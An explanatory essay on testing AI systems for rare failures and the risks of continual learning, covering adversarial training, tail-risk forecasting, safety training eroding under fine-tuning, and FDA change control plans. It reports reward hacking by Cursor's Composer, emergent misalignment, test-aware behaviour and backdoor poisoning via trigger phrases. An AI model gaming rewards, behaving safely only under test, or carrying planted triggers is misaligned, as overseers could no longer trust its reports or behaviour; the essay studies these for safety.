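Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended this approach to harms that the user defines. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The algorithm must satisfy

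Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns, and g is positive if that solution breaks the user's limit. If δ is 5%, the algorithm may return an unacceptable solution for at most 5% of the data sets it could receive. "No solution found" always counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that never returned anything else would satisfy the condition perfectly and be useless.

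The user has to recognise the harm but doesn't need to know its cause. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* gives the example of a medical researcher who can mark the blood-sugar records that contain dangerously low levels without knowing which insulin pump settings would produce them.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a program that calculates how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. They simulated the patients with a detailed model of human metabolism. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. The Seldonian algorithm could change the dosing policy only if it calculated, with enough confidence, that low blood sugar would not become more common.

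The researchers compared the Seldonian algorithm with a standard algorithm that used importance sampling to pick the policy with the best predicted reward. Although the reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, the standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

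The algorithm avoided the exponential growth in variance by choosing a complete dosing policy at random for each day. If an update makes a policy twice as likely, a day's record under that policy gets a weight of 2, however many doses the day includes. This works only if the patient has already tried a range of policies, so the designers need to start with a safe range. The algorithm also chose from a short list of possible changes, and its test relied on a standard statistical approximation.

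By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, even for simulated patients. The safety condition also compares average harm under the new and old policies, so it would allow a new policy that reduced mild episodes but occasionally caused a fatal one, unless the user's measure of harm gave fatal episodes enough weight. Thomas and colleagues say their algorithm is not meant for direct clinical use.

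### Searching for catastrophes

Random tests and old records may contain no examples of a rare failure, so engineers also search for failures deliberately. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Paul Christiano modelled this search. During training, a judge can examine any sequence of observations and actions, including an imaginary one, and decide whether it is catastrophic. For example, a quality analyst might watch a simulated car accelerate towards a pedestrian. Once the system is in use, there is no time to consult the judge, and the system fails if it causes even one catastrophe.

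With unlimited computing power, designers could run the learner in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever they found a catastrophe, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. A competent learner would eventually stop causing catastrophes. But an episode with only 100 yes-or-no observations has about 10³⁰ possible versions, which is too many to try.

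Christiano's practical substitute is adversarial training. A second program plays the environment and tries to make the learner cause a catastrophe. Each success becomes training data for both programs, and the learner begins a real episode only after its opponent has failed a set number of times in a row, though the opponent may fail because it is too weak. A red team, a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can take the opponent's role. Christiano warned that this approach has serious problems and probably cannot work on its own.

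The model also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objected that this assumption fails if the judge looks only at outcomes, because some environments produce a terrible outcome regardless of the learner's actions. Christiano's definition partly avoids this problem by counting something as a catastrophe only if the learner makes a catastrophically bad decision and its observations are plausible. The judge then has to recognise bad decisions, which becomes harder as the system becomes more capable than the judge. Christiano suggested that people working with other AI systems could act as the judge.

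### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification tries to replace the search with a proof that covers every input in a given range. For a neural network, a program can calculate the range of possible outputs layer by layer, but simple versions often give too wide a range. Suppose x is between 0 and 1 and a network calculates x − x. The result is always 0, but a program that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half and checking each half separately narrows this to −0.5 to 0.5. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of cases, so 20 rounds produce about a million for a single input variable.

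The National Academies report that researchers still benchmark the leading methods for proving safety guarantees on small image collections, at a scale orders of magnitude below that of current vision systems. The Academies judge it infeasible to scale existing methods to give meaningful guarantees for large language models. Researchers also have to state exactly what they want to prove. They can do this for small changes to an image's pixels, but it is much harder to describe every way that snow might change a street.

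### Finding a rare fall in 33 attempts

Search can find failures efficiently when a simulator identifies them automatically. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained programs to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall and to keep a simulated human body standing. A typical program for the human body fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester who ran 30,000 random episodes would have a 76% chance of seeing no falls.

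To find failures faster, the researchers trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. The final program failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions. They then drew many random starting conditions and ran the final program only from the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this until the program failed.

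| Task | Random episodes to find a failure | Episodes with the predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The first two columns of numbers are medians over five trained programs. For the standing task, the predictor reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

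Finding one failure does not show how common failures are. Uesato and colleagues estimated the failure rate by testing dangerous conditions more often and then correcting for this with importance sampling. Suppose one road in 1,000 is icy, but half of 1,000 tests use icy roads. If the car crashes in 50 of these 500 tests and in none of the others, each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Importance sampling works well here because the testers can choose where to collect data, whereas a clinic relying on old records cannot.

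The savings were smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because the tests had to cover every common type of failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the researchers needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the standing task, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the driving task.

The predictor depends on the final program failing in ways similar to its weaker predecessors. If training removes the old weaknesses but introduces a new one, the predictor may direct tests away from the new weakness. A simpler method, which repeats the situations that caused failures in training, found no failures for one of the five standing programs. That program had learned to handle those situations but still fell in others.

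### A filter for violent sentences

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a task that required human judgment. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model that continued short pieces of fiction, and treated any sentence describing an injury to a character as a catastrophe. They trained a filter to block such sentences, then paid people to write ones it would miss. A tool helped these attackers by highlighting important words and suggesting replacements. The researchers then added the successful attacks to the filter's training data.

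Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time needed to fool the filter, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. A person with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

Adversarial training did not make the filter measurably safer on ordinary text. People labelled about 100,000 random examples and found 2,447 injuries. The original filter missed two of them, and the three adversarially trained versions each missed two or three. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate. The low failure rate came largely from a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless examples.

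Daniel Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that his team had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury, and had fallen well short. After about 40 minutes of work, a colleague got the filter to pass a sentence in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The filter gave the sentence a 0.10% probability of describing an injury.

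Ziegler suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks rather than injuries in general. The team had updated it only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, so attackers could keep using the same tricks. The team had also asked attackers to make the filter's score as low as possible, which encouraged ambiguous cases instead of obvious injuries. Ziegler thought better choices might have produced a better result, so he did not conclude that adversarial training had failed in general. He regretted that the team's original announcement had been too positive.

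### Forecasting failures that have not happened

A red team can find failures without learning how many remain. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the risk directly, by calculating how likely a model is to trigger a detector for catastrophic outputs when its inputs come from a known source. The proposal assumes that the detector has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe but takes too many resources to run on every output after deployment.

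The risk of rare harmful behaviour is easier to estimate in language models because they assign a probability to each possible next word. Researchers can calculate how likely a model is to give a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to do so. They can then look for a pattern in the highest-risk queries and use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to extend it to rarer ones.

Suppose researchers calculate the risk of a harmful answer for 1,000 queries. The risk is above one in a million for 100 of them, above one in 100,000 for 10, and above one in 10,000 for one. Testing each query once would almost certainly produce no harmful answer. But queries get ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in risk. If this pattern continues, one query in a million has a risk above 10%.

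*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a system in use will receive at least one query with a risk above a given threshold. If F is the share of queries at or below that threshold, the chance over n queries is 1 − Fⁿ. In the paper's example, a million queries have a 63% chance of including one with a risk above 10%. A popular service could receive that many in a short time.

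*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested such forecasts on harmful information about 19 substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries. Complete harmful answers had very low probabilities, so the researchers measured the probability of revealing keywords instead. They forecast how often queries in deployment would exceed a risk threshold that no sampled query had reached, and they report that the forecasts were effective in all their settings.

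The results depended heavily on the pattern the researchers assumed. The log-normal, a common statistical curve, moderately underestimated the highest risks, which led to extreme underestimates of how often dangerous queries would occur. In the example above, a similar error could produce an estimate of one dangerous query in a billion when the true rate is one in a million. A pattern found in a small sample is not guaranteed to continue beyond it.

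These methods are a substantial improvement over counting failures, since they can give a warning before the first failure occurs. But they assume that queries in real use come from the same source as the test queries, which is false when an attacker is looking for the one dangerous query in a million. The forecasts also cover only the harms that researchers thought to measure.

### Situations that the tests never reached

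A clean result from a simulator, old records or a search applies only to the situations that method could reach, and most of the risk can lie in the others. Suppose tests cover 99.9% of the situations a car will meet and show a crash risk of one in a million in them. If we know nothing about the other 0.1%, the overall risk could be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 times the tested figure. More tests of the same kind would barely lower that upper limit.

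Using several methods helps only if they miss different kinds of dangerous behaviour. A simulator without ice, summer driving records and a search that varies only the shape of the road would all miss a failure that happens on an icy bridge.

Engineers can estimate how much their tests leave out before the new system acts. For example, human drivers could record the situations they meet, and engineers could check whether the tests included them. If 3,000 trips produced no untested situation, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of trips include one. But the engineers would have to recognise an untested situation, and the new system may take the car into situations that human drivers avoid.

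Tests can also mislead if the system behaves differently during them. Redwood's filter may have become stricter about sentences that looked like attacks but not about others. A misaligned system could deliberately behave safely only when it recognised a test. More tests that it could recognise would make the designers more confident without making the system safer.

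## What goes wrong when a deployed system keeps learning?

A test before deployment covers one version of a system. If the system keeps learning, it may later lose abilities it had during the test, including the ability to refuse a dangerous request. But a system that stops learning will slowly go out of date, which can also be dangerous.

### Four ways to keep learning

After deployment, a language model can take in new information in four ways. They differ mainly in what changes and in how easily someone can undo a mistake.

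| Form of learning | What changes | Who notices | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | The text the model is reading | One user, until the conversation ends | Start a new conversation |
| Stored memory | A separate database that the model consults | Usually one user or organisation | Correct or delete the entry |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, every few weeks or months | Everyone who uses the new version | Go back to the old version |
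| Live weight updates | The weights, during use | Everyone who shares those weights | Restore a saved copy |

Accounts from 2026 suggest that the developers of leading language models still rely on conversation, stored memory and periodic retraining. In January, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it. Praising the model in a chat does not change them, and if the model seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a database. In March, The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reported on a paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who complain that engineers have to collect new data and retrain a model whenever conditions change. In November, Inc. Russia still listed web search, external databases and expensive model updates as the ways to give a model new facts.

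The coding company Cursor is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its model Composer on users' reactions. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from real use, converts the reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. Daily Dose of Data Science dates this description to March 2026. For an earlier model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, Cursor reported a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

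Even this is very fast retraining rather than live learning in the strict sense, because each version stays the same for a few hours and passes automatic tests before release. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 1,750 a year, each with almost no safety record of its own. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) describes a faster interface and a choice of models, but does not report whether the training on users' reactions continues.

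Learning during use is easier to find outside language models. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes the system that the taxi company Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with passengers, which updates its estimates from matches as they happen. For language models, it is mostly still research. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen but adds a small module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which a model edited its weights directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

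### Does learning have to reach the weights?

Researchers disagree about whether live weight updates are necessary. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Dwarkesh Patel presents the case against them before arguing the opposite. A new employee may need six months to become useful, but a model could perhaps keep six months of experience in its context window, the text it can read at once. If an assistant handles 50,000 tokens per working day, six months comes to about 6 million tokens. According to Transformer, the longest windows held 1 to 2 million in January 2026, so they would need to be only three to six times longer.

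Patel replies that a store of raw text can't grow forever, and that people learn by compressing experience, which also helps them apply it to new cases. He adds that the most valuable information comes from deployment, such as what an organisation really does and which mistakes the model tends to make. Much of it is impossible to collect in a simulator, because nobody can replay an election or a business launch a thousand times.

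Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's view that this is a major obstacle. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that larger systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed founded a company to build continual learners. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any model of it, so the model needs continual correction.

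A recent experiment gives both sides some support. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented news events for 2030 to 2035, so no model could already know them. Their method, Synapse, uses one language model to write articles and practice questions about the events, then trains another model on this material. Inc. Russia reports that a Llama 3.1 model trained this way answered 73.7% of questions correctly, against 63.3% for one of the best alternatives. The advantage was largest for questions that connected several events. But the trained models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as the wind speed in an invented hurricane, and looking these up in a database worked better.

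Memory has a safety advantage because people can read and delete it. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, therefore recommend putting new information in a memory first, watching how the system uses it, and moving only what proves stable into the weights. They also warn that a memory can leak private information or contain stale or planted documents, so it needs rules about who can write to it and when entries expire.

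### Forgetting how to brake

When a network learns a new task, it may abruptly forget how to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. "Catastrophic" refers to how completely the knowledge disappears, not to the resulting harm, although that can be serious.

Suppose a very small network controls a car's brakes using two inputs. The first is 1 if there is an object ahead, and the second is 1 if that object flutters. The network calculates

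braking = w₁ × (object ahead) + w₂ × (object flutters),

where 1 means full braking. Engineers first train it on solid obstacles, and it ends up with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. They then find that the car also stops for plastic bags, so they train it on bags until it no longer brakes for them. Both inputs are 1 for a bag, so training lowers both weights equally until they add up to zero.

| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Braking for an obstacle | Braking for a bag |
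|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on obstacles | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After training on bags | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weights that suit both tasks | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The car now ignores bags but brakes at only half strength for a wall. The last row shows that the network was large enough for both tasks. It forgot because the training on bags did not penalise changes in how it treats obstacles.

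The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. If the engineers train on bags and obstacles together, only the weights in the last row fit both. Replay works well when the old data are still available, but storing them may be expensive or violate users' privacy.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects old knowledge without replaying old examples. It minimises

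loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the old task's predictions depend on that weight. In the braking network, it is the average square of the input that the weight multiplies. The obstacles had inputs of 1 and 0, so F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0. The penalty therefore applies to changes in w₁ but not w₂, and training on bags alone now ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.

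Engineers can also keep the old weights fixed and put new knowledge in separate ones. In the example, freezing w₁ and training only w₂ gives the same result. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most popular method of this kind for language models, replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A with a thickness of 16 together contain about 131,000. Sparse methods instead change only the few existing weights that matter most for the new example. Transformer notes that LoRA works better for small changes than for large new skills.

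All these remedies protect only what the old data or old weights capture. Suppose the original training data included no pedestrians in flapping coats. The first version of the network would still have braked fully for one, because its braking did not depend on fluttering. The version that handles both walls and bags perfectly doesn't brake for the pedestrian at all. Replay and EWC would not prevent this, because no old example showed that the behaviour mattered.

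### Losing the ability to learn

A network that learns for a long time may have the opposite problem and become unable to learn anything new. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call loss of plasticity, in 2024 by giving networks a long series of image tasks, each with new classes to tell apart. Standard networks learned the early tasks well but gradually got worse at learning later ones, until they did no better than a shallow network with far less capacity.

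One reason a network can lose its ability to learn is that some of its units stop responding to their inputs. Suppose a unit outputs 2x − 5 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and x is always between 0 and 2. The unit then always outputs 0. A small change to its weights doesn't alter that, so training can't determine which way to adjust them, and the unit stays dead. As more units die or become near copies of one another, the network has fewer useful units to learn with.

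Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a small share of the least useful units to new random values. Sequoia Capital quotes Sutton, one of the method's inventors, as saying that the ideas behind it make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". This is a strong claim, and the 2024 experiments mainly tested a network's ability to learn new tasks rather than its memory of old ones. Resetting units could also make a system less safe, because a unit that matters only in emergencies may look useless for months, and a rule based on recent use could erase it.

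### How safety training wears off

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo this even if all the new data are harmless. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples each from medicine, law and programming, one subject after another, and then extended the series to finance and science. Their safety score is the average of the model's refusal rate for harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from bias, each out of 100.

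| After training on | Ordinary training | With SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

A company that tracked only the model's usefulness would have missed the problem. After the first three subjects, the average score on medical, legal and programming tasks had risen from 38.2 to 62.7, and general knowledge had barely changed.

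This model was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This did not preserve the behaviour, because the added weights alter the output of every layer they touch. EWC did not help much either, leaving a score of 52.1 after three subjects. It protected the weights that mattered for the earlier subjects, which are not necessarily those that matter for refusing. Mixing 10% safety examples into the training data gave a score of 64.8.

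SafeAnchor looks for the directions in which a change to the LoRA weights would most affect the model's safe answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the variation. SafeAnchor then removes most or all of each update's movement in those directions. If an update would change two weights by (3, 4) and the safety direction is (1, 0), a strict version applies only (0, 4). After the model trains on each subject, SafeAnchor tests it on 200 harmful requests and, if refusals have dropped by more than 5%, briefly retrains it on safety examples.

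The loss in usefulness was small, at 1.3 points after three subjects, but the safety score still fell by about 2 points per subject. The experiment stopped at five subjects, but at that rate the score would be near 52 after 20. Meta released the model in July 2023, so it was almost three years old when the paper appeared in April 2026. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B-Instruct, another model from 2023. They say larger models need testing because earlier work suggests these return to their original behaviour more strongly.

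Part of the explanation may be that safety training is shallow. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that it mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so that the model begins with a refusal. The weakness has been public since 2023, when Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary, harmless data could make a model less safe. When the data was deliberately harmful, as few as 10 examples were enough to do this.

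In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) investigated which harmless examples weaken a model's safety when it is trained on them. They measured each example's gradient, which determines how training on it changes the model's weights. They trained newer models on 3,000 examples with large gradients, 3,000 with medium gradients or 3,000 chosen at random. Before this training, 2.1% of attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded. Afterwards, 18.4% succeeded with the large-gradient examples, 12.7% with the random ones and 5.8% with the medium-gradient ones.

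The examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers. A chat model normally writes a full reply, so training it to answer "yes" or "Paris" changes it a lot, and part of that change seems to reverse its safety training. Someone checking the data for offensive content would find nothing wrong with these examples.

Selecting examples with medium gradients also helped over a sequence of four tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate was 16.6% after ordinary training and 6.0% after training on the selected examples. Selecting examples at random gave 11.8%, so training on less data may account for almost half of the improvement. The method needs no special safety data, which makes it easy to combine with methods like SafeAnchor. Neither paper tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

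### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides making a model less likely to refuse, training can make it behave badly without being asked. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should rule over humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Later in 2025, other researchers reproduced it in much smaller open models, in some cases by training them on bad medical advice.

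A control experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the examples matters. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class, the trained model didn't become hostile. One possible explanation is that training on secretly harmful code strengthens a general pattern of harming the user, which the model applies elsewhere.

If a system learns from its users, a flaw in one kind of feedback could spread to everything else it does. For example, users might reward quick code that works but has a security hole nobody notices. The experiments do not show that this would happen, because they used consistently bad data and real feedback is mixed. But they do show that engineers have to test more than a model's code after updating its coding ability.

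### Systems that choose their own data

After deployment, a system's actions help determine what data it gets next. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes by what it shows them. Lyft's matching algorithm also changes the problem it must solve next, because each match moves a driver to a different part of the city.

Such a feedback loop can stop a system from discovering its mistakes. Suppose a hospital program selects which patients to scan for a disease and learns from the results. If 2% of young patients have the disease, there is a 67% chance that its first 20 scans of young patients will find no cases. If the program then stops scanning young patients, it gets no further results for them. It could keep learning from other patients for years without correcting the error, and its records would contain no missed cases.

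When Cursor trained its model Composer, it discarded cases where the model tried to use a tool, such as a program that reads files, but sent an invalid command. Training then pushed the model towards sending broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded case could not lower its reward. For example, a model that succeeds at 70 out of 100 tasks, earning +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, has an average reward of 0.4. If it sends a broken command on 25 of the 30 tasks it would fail, only 75 cases remain, and the average rises to 0.87 although the model has not become any better. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

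In another case, Composer began asking the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Asking for help is usually a safe habit, but it asked so often that the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes such tricks easier to catch, since real users complain when a model doesn't do its job. An edited version of Composer did improve on two measures of user satisfaction by 2% to 3%. But Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Users can complain about a useless answer in that time, but a security hole may not cause trouble for a year, too late to affect the reward.

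### A few bad examples

Anyone who can use a continually learning system can also try to teach it something. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to pick up conversation from people on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day. Tay is an imperfect example of corrupted learning, because people had told it to repeat some of the worst messages. Transformer gives the same risk as a reason frozen weights are currently a good thing.

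An attacker may need to supply only a little of the data. In a 2025 study, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in the training data of language models to create a hidden response to a trigger phrase. A few hundred documents were enough, and larger models trained on far more data did not need noticeably more. If 300 are enough, they make up 0.03% of a million documents but only 0.0003% of 100 million. A larger collection therefore offers little protection and makes the planted documents harder to find.

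The hidden response in that study was only meaningless text, and the models learned it in their original training. Teaching a deployed system something more dangerous through user feedback could be harder. But a popular system takes in a lot of data from strangers. Behdin and colleagues say Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. If one in a million came from someone trying to corrupt such a system, it would face over 400 attempts a day.

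Bad data can also arrive without an attacker. If a worn sensor reports a clear road when there is an obstacle, a car that learns from that data will learn the wrong lesson every time it drives. Stored memories can also contain false data, but a person who finds a false entry can delete it. Once thousands of examples have altered the same weights, removing the effect of one usually means going back to an earlier version and losing whatever else the system has learned since.

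### Why a fixed system can also become unsafe

Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed systems should keep learning despite these dangers. A fixed policy suits a task like checkers, which has been solved, so more learning could not improve a perfect program's play. Most real environments are too complicated to solve, and they keep changing. Parts wear out, laws and goals change, situations come up that training didn't cover, and the system's own actions alter its surroundings. As a result, a policy that was safe on the first day may be unsafe two years later.

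In a simulation called the Rusting Pendulum, friction slowly builds up in a joint. A fixed controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning continues to work. Worn brakes could cause the same problem in a car. If wear reduces the deceleration in the earlier example from 8 to 6 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 33 metres to stop instead of 25, and a controller that still assumes 25 will brake too late.

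The usual answer is to retrain the system from time to time. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a kind of continual learning, but performance drops between rounds, and people have to notice the drop. To "make adaptation safer than stagnation", they recommend learning continuously where the system receives a reliable measure of its performance. They also want constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

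The evidence from Lyft and Cursor Tab is encouraging, but it comes from tasks where mistakes do little harm. Lyft's system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened waiting times. Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. A bad match delays a passenger by a few minutes, and a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. Neither case shows how often continual learning would introduce a fatal error into a system that could make one.

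The argument is strongest for changes that first show up in harmless data. Every gentle stop gives a car some information about its brakes, so it can adapt to wear long before an emergency. Neural-Fly, the drone controller described earlier, adapts to wind in a similar way. The argument is much weaker for sudden dangers. Behdin and colleagues mention rare events with very bad outcomes that a system may wrongly treat as impossible. If the first such event is a fatal crash, the reward signal arrives too late, and a system that keeps learning does no better than a fixed one.

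### What evidence would decide the question?

The most important quantities are how quickly a system becomes less safe if nobody changes it and how often an update introduces a dangerous fault. Suppose the monthly risk of a serious accident is 10 in a million just after an update and rises by 10 in a million every month. Suppose also that each update has a 500-in-a-million chance of causing such an accident. The table gives the average monthly risk per million.

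| Months between updates | From being out of date | From updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 105 |
| 60 | 305 | 8 | 313 |

Under these assumptions, the best interval is

√(2 × risk per update / monthly increase in risk),

or 10 months. If better testing cut the risk per update to 20 in a million, the best interval would be two months. A system that updates every five hours has about 146 updates a month. To keep the total risk from updates at 50 in a million, each one could have a risk of only about one in 3 million. The model is simple, since it assumes that every update brings the system fully up to date, but it shows why the answer may differ between a drone in changing winds and a surgical robot in a stable operating theatre.

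Nobody has published reliable values of both quantities for a high-stakes system. One way to estimate them would be to run three copies of the same system under the same changing conditions for a year or more, with one frozen, one retrained on a schedule and one learning continuously. Engineers would have to count serious errors separately, because an average can hide them, as the rising task scores did in the SafeAnchor experiment. They could test for dangers too rare or too harmful to wait for by putting all three copies through the same simulated emergencies every month.

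The people running the system would also need to see what each update changed. Abbas and colleagues propose giving the old and new versions the same requests and measuring how often the type of response differs, for example when one version refuses and the other answers. If 12 of 1,000 responses differ in type, the drift is 1.2%, and a person can look at all 12. The measure misses cases where both versions answer but the new answer is wrong, so someone has to check the content too.

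If the frozen copy's serious errors increased while the continuous learner's stayed level, that would support Behdin and colleagues even for dangerous tasks. If the continuous learner did better on average but began failing old emergency tests, the case for slower, separately tested updates would be stronger. The result would apply only to the kinds of change that occurred during the trial, so a year without a sudden new danger would provide little evidence of how any of the three would cope with one.

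## How can an approved system be allowed to change?

A regulator usually approves a medical device or an aircraft system after examining tests of one version. If the system then keeps learning, people soon use a version that nobody has tested. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes this conflict at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer making a significant change generally has to apply again, so a company that retrained its program every month might have to apply every month.

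### Approving changes in advance

The FDA allows an authorised device to change under a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain.

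Suppose a company sells a program that looks for lung disease in scans and wants to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. Its plan would have three parts.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the company may make | Retraining on scans from new hospitals, for the same disease and the same kinds of patient |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | The new version must find at least as many cases as the old one |
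| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests deal with the risks | The program may get worse on older scanners, so the company must test those too |

The FDA wants the impact assessment to cover the effect of each change and the combined effect of all the changes. It also recommends testing the program on data that was not used in training, generally from different sites. Sites matter because, according to the National Academies, a program trained at a university hospital often does worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

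If the new version misses a pass mark, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company departs from the plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop sales.

The guidance covers updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning, so it does not forbid live learning. But the company has to specify the changes in advance, which is hard for a system that might learn almost anything from its users.

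### A lung-scan program updated under its plan

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from similar diseases before they consider a biopsy. The FDA authorised version 1, which uses only the patient's scan, along with a plan for changing it. Version 2 adds another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the system uses version 1.

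*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Under the plan, neither measure in the table could fall by more than 10 percentage points. The new version also had to find more than 30% of cases and correctly clear more than 80% of patients without the disease.

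| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients whom it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because even the low end of each range is far above −10. The test does not show that version 2 is better, since both ranges include zero. The two versions gave different results for only 10 patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was correct for 8 of them. Among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases, so the extra information did not help where the disease is hardest to detect.

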